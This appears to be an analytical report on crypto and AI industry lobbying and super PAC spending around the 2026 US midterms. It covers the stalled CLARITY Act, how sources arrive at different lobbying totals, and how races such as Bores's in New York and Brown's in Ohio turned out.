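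The pressure was strong enough that even Kirsten Gillibrand of New York voted against the bill. She had long been one of crypto's most outspoken supporters in the Senate and was running the Democrats' Senate campaign committee. Sledge reports that she was privately urging colleagues to advance the bill only hours before the vote. He attributes her reversal to the scale of Trump's profits, which had made centrist Democrats reluctant to side with the industry in public.

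In 2025 the industry had lost a first vote over the same issue, then gained the votes of eighteen Democrats within six weeks. This time the bill was much broader, Trump had made far more money, and the midterms were seven weeks away. Any of these could explain why the Democrats kept opposing the bill, but we can't tell from the vote alone which mattered most. The Senate had not voted on the bill again by December 1, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026).

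Investors treated the vote as a serious loss for some companies. Coinbase's shares fell about 6 percent over the week and Circle's about 16 percent, while Bitcoin fell 3 percent (Duprey, 2026, *CLARITY Act Fails Senate Test*). The bill mattered least for Bitcoin because both agencies already treat it as a commodity.

### Would the bill have protected customers?

Supporters argue that many Americans already own crypto, so blocking the bill leaves them with less protection. VanGrack called it "an abomination" that tens of millions of people invest in products without clear oversight. Cynthia Lummis, the Wyoming Republican who led work on the bill, stressed its rules on how exchanges must keep customers' assets, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Such rules address the danger shown by the exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022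 after secretly passing billions of dollars of customers' money to a trading firm its founder owned.

The industry also wants rules that will outlast one president. The SEC sued many crypto companies under Joe Biden and dropped most of those cases under Trump. A company can't easily plan a ten-year investment when policy may change every four years. Trade associations also argue that unclear rules drive jobs abroad.

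Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, has made the broadest argument against the bill. She warned in 2025 that an ordinary company such as Tesla might put its shares on a blockchain and escape SEC oversight. Supporters replied that a tokenised share would still be a share under the bill, and that does seem to be the intention. The harder cases are tokens that only resemble shares, such as one that depends on a company's work for its value but gives holders no claim on the company's profits. Under the *Howey* test, the SEC can often treat such a token as a security. The bill would have let many of them trade as commodities, with fewer disclosures.

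The CFTC's small size would also have left customers less protected than the text of the bill suggests. Rules that separate customers' money from an exchange's own only help if somebody checks that exchanges follow them. The CFTC has mostly supervised professional markets, and it would have had to inspect a retail industry with millions of customers. Congress could have fixed this with a larger budget, so it is more a reason to amend the bill than to have no bill.

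### The regulators and the next Congress

The agencies have meanwhile given the industry part of what it wanted. In November 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who had advised crypto companies before his appointment, said that most tokens being traded were not securities. The SEC issued a formal interpretation with a similar view in March 2026, and the CFTC joined it. According to *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had finished writing its stablecoin rules by the end of October.

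But agencies can't do everything the bill would have done. The SEC can decide not to treat a token as a security, but only Congress can give the CFTC power to license and inspect the exchanges where people buy it. For now, no federal market regulator routinely supervises that trading. Exchanges benefit in the short term because they are free of the SEC's rules and not yet subject to the CFTC's, but their customers lack the custody rules that Lummis wanted. A later SEC could reverse the interpretation, though courts might be reluctant to punish companies that had relied on it.

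*Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026) explained that the bill expires with this Congress on January 3, 2027. Lummis was still arguing for it in mid-November, but government funding takes up most of the remaining weeks. She and Tillis, two of the Republicans who worked hardest on a compromise, are retiring. In the next Congress, Warren is likely to chair the Banking Committee, and Sherrod Brown of Ohio, whom crypto super PACs had spent heavily to defeat, will probably chair Agriculture.

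Joseph Chalom, head of Sharplink, which holds a large reserve of the token ether, expects the bill to stay stalled until 2028 (*EconoTimes' Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028 (2026)*). Lummis had warned that failure could leave the country without comprehensive rules until 2030, according to COIN360. Her date is plausible because from January the Democratic chairs can insist on ethics limits that cover the president, and Trump can veto any bill that contains them. Unless he accepts such limits or Democrats give them up, a market structure law will probably have to wait until he leaves office in 2029.

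Ron Hammond, head of policy at the crypto firm Wintermute, told Roberts that companies that have or are seeking bank charters have the most to lose from Warren's return. She could ally with traditional banks to block or roll back those charters. Circle and Ripple both won preliminary approval for national trust banks in December 2025, and World Liberty applied for a charter a month later. Warren and other Democrats on the committee have since drafted a bill to stop presidents from owning or controlling banks, according to Roll Call. As chair she could summon executives and demand documents, but the comptroller of the currency, whom Trump appointed, decides on charters.

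## Spending on federal lobbying, sector by sector

Meta reported spending $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported about $11 million. Their spending is growing much faster than Meta's, but some widely quoted totals probably include part of it twice.

The table gives the spending each company itself reported, in millions of dollars. These figures should already include fees paid to outside lobbying firms.

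| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | – | 17.89 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Alphabet | – | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 9.36 | about 2.3 | 2.69 | – |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.97 | 1.29 | 1.25 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | just under 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
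| Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together | 3.1 | 11.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | nearly 6 |

LegiList collects Anthropic's quarterly filings. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) gives Nvidia's total for 2025. OpenAI's yearly figures come from PowerMap (2026) and from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which summarises a count by Issue One. Axios reported most of the figures for the first and second quarters of 2026, and Gold reported Meta's for the third. A dash marks a figure missing from these accounts.

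Apple spent $2.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, and Microsoft spent $2 million, according to Axios. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The venture firm's total is higher because it also has lobbyists on staff.

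The tallies behind the table don't cover Coinbase, Ripple or the crypto trade associations. Coinbase reported spending about $2.9 million on lobbying in 2023, close to OpenAI's total for 2025 and about a ninth of Meta's. Crypto companies have spent far more on elections than on lobbying.

Trade associations' lobbying totals can also be small. NetChoice reported only $60,000 for the second quarter of 2026 and TechNet $440,000, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). NetChoice has fought social media laws in courts across the country, but lawsuits don't count as lobbying, so its lobbying total is a poor measure of how much it does for its members.

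### Growth and numbers of lobbyists

The AI developers' lobbying spending is growing from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Meta reported $19 million for the first nine months of 2026, which puts it on course for about $25 million for the year, slightly less than in 2025.

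Percentage increases can make the newer companies look like bigger spenders than they are. Axios calculated that Anthropic spent 344 percent more on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though the exact figures in the filings give 333 percent. The increase was $1.2 million, an amount Meta spent about every 18 days that spring.

Nvidia's lobbying spending has risen and fallen with the bills that threaten its sales. It reported $1.9 million for the third quarter of 2025, more than half of its total for the first three quarters, according to Legis1. Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act at the time. After the act failed, Nvidia's spending fell to $1.25 million by the second quarter of 2026.

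Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that the two developers together spent $3.17 million that quarter. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, but OpenAI spent slightly less than Nvidia did. All three spent more than ever before in the next quarter, according to 24 Orë's Albanian news report *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026). That would put Nvidia's spending above $1.9 million again, while it was lobbying against the chip provisions in the new defense bill.

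ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, spent a record $10.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, when Congress passed a law to force a sale of TikTok or ban it, and $8.3 million in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, after the sale of TikTok's American business, ByteDance and the new American company together reported spending $1.88 million, according to Issue One.

Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, including 31 from outside firms that represented at least two of the six. Fortune had reported 307 for the same companies in the first quarter. Alphabet, which went from 88 lobbyists to 111, accounts for the whole increase. Meta stayed at 86, and the combined total for the other four fell from 133 to 127.

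Alphabet paid for more lobbyists than Meta but reported less spending. Some of Alphabet's lobbyists probably work for outside firms and split their time among many clients, but each counts as one person however little they do for Alphabet. Nvidia named only five in-house lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of 2026. Most had worked in Congress or federal agencies, and one had been policy adviser to a member of the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025.

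### Compared with revenue and with other industries

Lobbying costs these companies very little compared with what they earn. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), and its $5.9 million of lobbying was about $91 per million dollars of that revenue.

Younger companies spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying. OpenAI spent roughly $230 per million dollars of its 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion. Anthropic's ratio was higher, because it reported slightly more lobbying spending and had much less revenue. Nvidia spent only about $23 per million. Following Congress takes a certain number of lobbyists whatever a company's size, so these ratios probably reflect how fast the companies' revenue has grown more than how much they care about policy.

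Technology also accounts for a modest share of all federal lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) put the industry's 2025 spending at a record $109 million, about 2 percent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList counted for all federal lobbying that year. Electric and gas utilities were on track to spend about $150 million, up from $132 million in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

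Makers of drugs and health products spent well over $350 million on lobbying in 2024, more than three times the technology total for the following year. According to LegiList, their main association, PhRMA, has reported $488 million since 2007, or about $25 million a year. Meta alone now spends slightly more than that each year. The American Bankers Association (ABA), which opposed parts of the crypto bills, usually reports around $10 million a year, less than half of Meta's total but several times what Coinbase reported in 2023. Banks also lobby individually and through state and community-bank associations, so the ABA's total understates the industry's lobbying.

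Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, several times what the developers spent on lobbying.

### Why POGO's total is higher

POGO's figures for combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are about $1.5 million to $1.7 million higher than the companies' own reports in both the second and third quarters of 2026. POGO put third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter, while the companies' filings show nearly $6 million, according to 24 Orë. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, when the companies reported $4.42 million.

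POGO most likely added the fees reported by outside lobbying firms to the companies' own reported totals. If a company spends $1 million on its own staff and pays a lobbying firm $60,000, the company reports $1.06 million in expenses and the firm reports $60,000 in income. Adding the two gives $1.12 million, which counts the $60,000 twice.

The fees are about the right size to explain the gap. Congress.wiki lists $240,000 in four filings by Aquia Group, which lobbies for Anthropic, an average of $60,000 per filing. It also lists four filings by the Nickles Group reporting $320,000 from Nvidia, an average of $80,000. At those rates, 20 to 30 contracts among the three companies would account for the gap, or fewer if some firms charge more.

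The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) shows a similar gap. It puts Anthropic's spending for the last two quarters of 2025 at $1.18 million and $1.1 million, but the company reported $1.01 million and $840,000. Three or four outside firms on Aquia's terms would account for most of the difference.

The lower totals are the better estimate because the rules require companies to include the fees in their own reports. This doesn't prove that POGO counted the money twice, since adding the fees would be correct if a company had wrongly left them out.

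The method affects the growth rate as well as the total. By their own reports, the three companies increased their spending by about a third between the second and third quarters, compared with POGO's figure of 23 percent. If POGO did add outside fees, it understated the growth, because those fees barely changed while the companies' own totals rose. Since the start of 2024, POGO counted about $37 million, while the companies' reports come to roughly $28 million.

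### Other reasons why totals disagree

Some discrepancies have causes other than double counting. Issue One gave Alphabet's spending in the second quarter of 2026 as $5.3 million, while Axios gave Google's as $3.57 million. The two agree about Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so Issue One probably didn't add outside fees and more likely included subsidiaries that file their own reports, such as the self-driving car company Waymo. The lower figure is more useful for studying Google's lobbying on AI, and the higher one for studying Alphabet's overall presence in Washington.

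Issue One found that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. A line at the top of the article mistakenly gives this as the total for April to June alone. Issue One had counted $20 million for the first quarter, so the second-quarter total was about $22 million. That is too small to include Amazon, which usually spends more than $4 million a quarter, so Issue One's figures cover only part of the industry.

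Companies also use different definitions of lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions and Nvidia under the tax code's, which include state-level work and public advertising but cover fewer federal officials. If Nvidia's staff lobbied a mid-ranking political appointee at the Commerce Department, its total might leave the cost out, while Anthropic would have to include the cost of the same conversation. People outside the companies cannot convert a total reported under one set of definitions into the other.

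The largest disagreement is over the cost of Nvidia's campaign to keep selling chips to China, which CBS News put at nearly $10.5 million. Pritchard compared this figure with the public filings and could not find the source of about $3.7 million. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which took part in the campaign, may have spent some of the money. Nvidia's own reports for 2025 add up to less than half the CBS figure, even though they include its lobbying on all other subjects.

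### What the $130 million for AI includes

Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025 uses yet another measure, the income outside lobbying firms received from any client whose report contained at least one of a list of keywords. The list includes "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot", but also "big data", "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses".

Bloomberg Government counted a firm's whole fee even when its report listed several issues, because firms don't have to break down their income by issue. If a hospital chain paid a lobbying firm $80,000 to work on Medicare payments, drug prices and medical chatbots, the AI total included all $80,000.

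The figure also excludes the lobbying spending that companies reported for themselves, including the salaries of Meta's and OpenAI's own lobbyists. It can't include fees for advice from firms that haven't registered to lobby for the client. For example, Ian Kalin, who runs the defense company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that he works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on AI messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose those fees.

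The total therefore overstates what outside firms earned from AI alone and understates companies' total spending on AI policy. It is more useful for showing a trend, but only if the method stays the same. Bloomberg Government counted a record $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the supposed record later that year. The two counts must have used different methods, so the apparent jump from $37 million to $53 million in one quarter isn't reliable.

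Oprysko also found that more than 100 clients had hired lobbyists on AI for the first time. This fits with Public Citizen's count, which shows that AI lobbyists work overwhelmingly for corporate interests, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). But many of those clients don't make AI. Keenan Austin Reed, head of the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because every client now has some interest in the subject.

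### Data centers and electricity

AI companies need large data centers, which require land, permits and a lot of electricity. State and local governments decide most of these matters, but companies still lobby Washington because federal agencies review projects on federal land, regulate long-distance power lines and can change the tax rules. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up data center permits.

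Most of the companies want faster approvals, but they ask for different kinds of help:

- Anthropic lobbied for simpler permitting in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. In February 2026 it promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers.
- OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.
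- Google wants quicker approval of new transmission lines.
- Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers.
- Amazon wanted to draw more power directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but federal regulators rejected the arrangement in November 2024.
- Meta lobbied on energy infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, as Axios found.
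- Nvidia lobbied the Energy Department on AI and energy that year without naming a bill. It sells more chips when its customers can build sooner.

The main dispute is over who pays. If a utility builds a $500 million power line for one data center and spreads the cost over a million households, each household pays $500. If the data center pays, households pay nothing unless it closes early and leaves them with the rest of the bill. Microsoft's and Anthropic's promises address this objection, but either company could change its plans, and competitors that make no such promise aren't covered.

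Utilities are sometimes allies and sometimes opponents. They gain a large customer when a data center connects to the grid, but they can lose money if it connects straight to a power plant and avoids paying for the network. Two utilities, AEP and Exelon, opposed the Pennsylvania arrangement for that reason. Utilities' lobbying has grown partly because of such questions, though they also lobby on subsidies and pollution rules.

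### Copyright

Developers train their models on books, articles, music and images, often without the owners' permission. They argue that this is *fair use*, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without payment. OpenAI, Google and Meta each asked the White House in March 2025 to protect this practice. OpenAI warned that Chinese developers would otherwise have an advantage because they would still train on the same material.

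Microsoft and Anthropic have made the fair use argument in court. In June 2025 a federal judge largely accepted Anthropic's argument, ruling that the company could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Nvidia has also relied on fair use against authors who sued it.

The music industry spends a lot to oppose the technology companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did, according to Bloomberg Government. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple, Anthropic or AMD did. The technology companies' opponents on this issue therefore have comparable resources, at least for outside lobbyists. Academic publishers also hired a Washington firm at the end of 2025.

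Mitch Glazier, who heads the recording association, argues that weaker copyright would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world". He told Bloomberg Government that the administration's view had changed considerably between May and December 2025. Glazier and OpenAI both cite foreign competition, but American copyright law does little to stop a Chinese company from copying a song. The law mainly determines whether American developers must pay American musicians, so both sides' arguments about China are weaker than their arguments about who should get the money.

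### Government contracts

AI companies also lobby to sell to the government, and the Defense Department is the most valuable customer. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The next month Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to the Washington Examiner. OpenAI had a defense agreement of the same size and made federal agencies a similar $1 offer. The $1 prices make sense if the companies expect agencies to pay much more once their staff depend on the products.

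Anthropic wants the government to buy its models but refuses to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. Axios linked Anthropic's record lobbying in early 2026 to this dispute, which had gone to court. An elected government has a fair claim to decide how its military uses what it buys, but a company can decline to sell for a purpose it considers dangerous. It is harder to say whether officials may punish a company for declining. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work in February 2026 and said it included similar limits.

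Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply cloud computing to the Defense Department and want it to run more AI on their services. Meta has let American defense agencies and their contractors use its open-weight Llama models since November 2024. Nvidia lobbied the department about chips and AI in the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with companies that have sold weapons for decades. Lockheed Martin, Honeywell and the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls increasingly mention AI in their lobbying reports, usually as part of a product they already sell, according to an OpenSecrets analysis published by Truthout. Huntington Ingalls, for instance, tied AI to its unmanned ships. If Congress pays for AI as part of a ship, much of the money goes to the shipbuilder, whereas a separate contract for an AI model could go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

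## Super PACs and the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections and crypto super PACs spent $170.5 million, according to White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Molly White, a writer critical of both industries, takes her figures from Federal Election Commission filings and counts only spending for or against particular candidates. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, put the crypto total at roughly $200 million. By comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported about $14 million of federal lobbying for the first nine months of 2026.

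### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz have been the main donors to Fairshake, a super PAC formed in 2023. Its two affiliates are Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Hardly any voters choose a senator because of crypto, which was a problem for Fairshake in 2024.

Fairshake began by raising far more money than it needed for any one race. A large reserve can influence politicians before the group spends it. A member of Congress who is thinking of opposing a crypto bill has to consider that Fairshake might spend $10 million against her in her next primary, which is more than she can raise herself.

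Fairshake spread modest sums among candidates in both parties who were already likely to win, which earned it some goodwill and a long list of victories. It saved its largest sums for a few close races and a few opponents. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate race, and crypto groups spent $40.1 million on the Ohio race in which Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat.

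The advertisements seldom mentioned crypto. Those against Porter accused her of misleading voters about her corporate donors. An advertisement about crypto would have changed few votes and revealed who was paying for it. Tech-funded groups did the same in the Illinois primaries of March 2026. Fortune (2026) called this a "coy strategy", but the groups' spending became an issue anyway.

Fairshake and its affiliates were less bipartisan in 2026 than in 2024. They spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). In 2024 the industry had spent about $10 million each to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate seats. White found that no Democrat got more than about $1 million of crypto industry help in a general election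 in 2026. Nearly a third of the $45 million she counted as helping Democrats paid for attacks, mostly on other Democrats in primaries.

### Who copied it

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public Citizen calls such committees "corporate supremacist" super PACs. Campaign Legal Center found that AI donors had closely followed the crypto industry's model, and some of the same people are involved in both efforts. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm helped fund the crypto super PAC Fairshake, are also the largest donors to the AI super PAC Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had worked for Fairshake.

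| | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (nonprofit only), Dario Amodei, donors it has not named | Meta |
| Affiliates | Defend American Jobs, Protect Progress | American Mission, Think Big, Build American AI | Defending Our Values, Jobs and Democracy, Public First Action | American Tech Excellence, META California, Forge the Future, Making Our Tomorrow |
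| Money raised | About $193 million in hand in January 2026 | More than $140 million announced by April 2026 | More than $80 million announced by June 2026 | $65 million in the two largest |
| Declared aim | Elect candidates who support crypto | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger AI safeguards | Elect state politicians who support AI |

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Zac Moffatt, the group's co-strategist, told Fox News that it supports "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework on AI.

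Leading the Future's announced totals are hard to check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network said it had raised more than $140 million. That month, its super PACs had disclosed only $50 million in donations. Pledges and gifts to Build American AI, its advocacy nonprofit, could explain much of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, reports that the group also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

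Fairshake never had a well-funded rival, but Leading the Future soon did. Public First, led by Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, began a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its priorities include more transparency from AI companies, export controls on chips, and opposition to preemption without a strong federal standard (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). By the end of June its nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against Leading the Future (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July the nonprofit started a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative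 AI project*, 2026).

Meta has concentrated on state campaigns. By the middle of 2026 it had put $45 million into American Tech Excellence and $20 million into META California, but neither had started spending, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Its two active committees, in Texas and Illinois, had spent $1.9 million. White's $79 million figure covers only Congress, so it excludes Meta's state campaigns.

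### The condition on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. It barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, but many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Neither the company nor the recipient disclosed the restriction until April, when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Public First had probably benefited from looking richer than it was.

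Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). This time it announced that the group could not spend either gift to help or hurt candidates at any level of government. The company said it wanted to support public education and policy work.

The condition limits how Public First can spend Anthropic's money, but the gifts could still help the group spend more on elections. Lawyers usually think that an advocacy nonprofit must spend less than half of its money on politics. If the group had only $40 million in unconditional gifts from other donors, it could spend just under $20 million on elections. Adding Anthropic's $40 million for the education work would let it spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections and stay below half. There is no evidence that Public First Action has come near that limit, though it gave $2.65 million to the super PAC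 that supported Alex Bores in New York.

Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. In an advertisement described by Transformer, Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it might count as education.

Anthropic's executives can give to super PACs as individuals. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). He and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is also through an individual, Brockman, but his gift was 25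 times as large as Amodei's and had no comparable restriction.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. When he ran for the open seat in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. He was an ideal target for Fairshake's method because beating him would warn every state legislator considering a similar bill. Bores wrote in The Nation's *Alex Bores* that the result would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all".

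The attacks on Bores mostly avoided the RAISE Act and instead criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir.

According to Sledge, the two AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, about two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. Sataua's figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First. The two counts probably include different allied groups and late payments.

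Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending may not have caused it. Nearly twice as much AI money was spent supporting Bores as opposing him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, so a large part of it came from sources other than the two networks.

The result also did little to change how the district will be represented on AI, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Any gain for Leading the Future was in warning others. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that such campaigns are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". But Public First also showed that a legislator who takes on the industry can expect millions of dollars in help, so legislators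 in other states could reasonably have taken either a warning or encouragement from the race.

Bores, who had an obvious reason to find some good in a defeat, told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also found that the groups' money had made AI more visible to voters. This visibility is a disadvantage for an industry whose method depends on voters not noticing it.

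### Sherrod Brown in Ohio

Brown, a Democrat, had chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of crypto's toughest critics in Congress. After he lost his seat to Bernie Moreno in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that being against crypto was "a good way to end your career".

In 2026 Brown ran in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat, which JD Vance had left to become vice-president. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to defeat him, but he won. They spent about $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown, according to Grigera Naón. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that this was the most the industry had ever spent on a race and nearly five times what it spent on any other in 2026.

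Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026), which quotes Politico, gives a lower figure of $55 million. That figure may cover only Fairshake's network, because other crypto groups also spent money in Ohio.

The national mood probably explains both of Brown's results better than the advertisements do. In 2024 Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, while Brown lost by less than four. A Democrat could easily have lost in a state Trump won so easily, even without crypto money against him. Two years later, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and Ohio's governorship. Fairshake claimed too much credit in 2024, but its loss in 2026 doesn't prove its advertisements were useless, since Husted might have lost by more without them.

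The loss still damages Fairshake, because its reputation rested on the claim that it had ended Brown's career. He returns to the Senate for the rest of Vance's term, knowing that the industry has twice tried to keep him out.

### What a 92 percent win rate measures

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent money on, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports a much worse record. The network's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

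Fairshake and White count nearly the same number of wins. White's figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, or 91 percent. The small gap could come from a race still undecided when one of them counted, or from different treatment of candidates who won a primary and then lost in November. The main difference is that Fairshake gives every race equal weight, while White separates the races by how close they were and also counts the money.

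A super PAC can have a high win rate even if it spends most of its money on a losing candidate. For example, a super PAC that spent $150,000 supporting each of 90 candidates who were certain to win, and $60 million on one close race that it lost, could advertise a 99 percent success rate, although 82 percent of its money would have gone to the losing race. Fairshake's actual spending wasn't that lopsided, but 26 congressional seats each drew about $150,000 of crypto money in 2026.

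White calls a race competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, classed it as a toss-up or only leaning toward one party. For primaries, she relies on whether the polls were close. Her figures for all crypto super PACs, not just Fairshake's, show how much the type of race matters:

| Millions of dollars | Winning side | Losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries, favorites | 28.1 | 0 |
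| Primaries, competitive races and underdogs | 30.8 | 17.9 |
| General elections, favorites | 10.4 | 0 |
| General elections, competitive races and underdogs | 13.5 | 69.5 |

Altogether, $87.4 million, or 51 percent of the money, went to the losing side. In the races that were in doubt, two-thirds did. The zeros in the table make the industry's record look slightly better than it was, because the table classifies primary money by the primary's result, and four favorites who won their primaries lost in November.

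Crypto groups did much better in competitive primaries than in competitive general elections. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party regardless of advertising. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and voters may know little about them, so a few million dollars can matter more. Crypto groups backed primary winners such as the Republican Andy Barr in Kentucky, who then won Mitch McConnell's old Senate seat. But they also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate by nearly eight points and then the seat.

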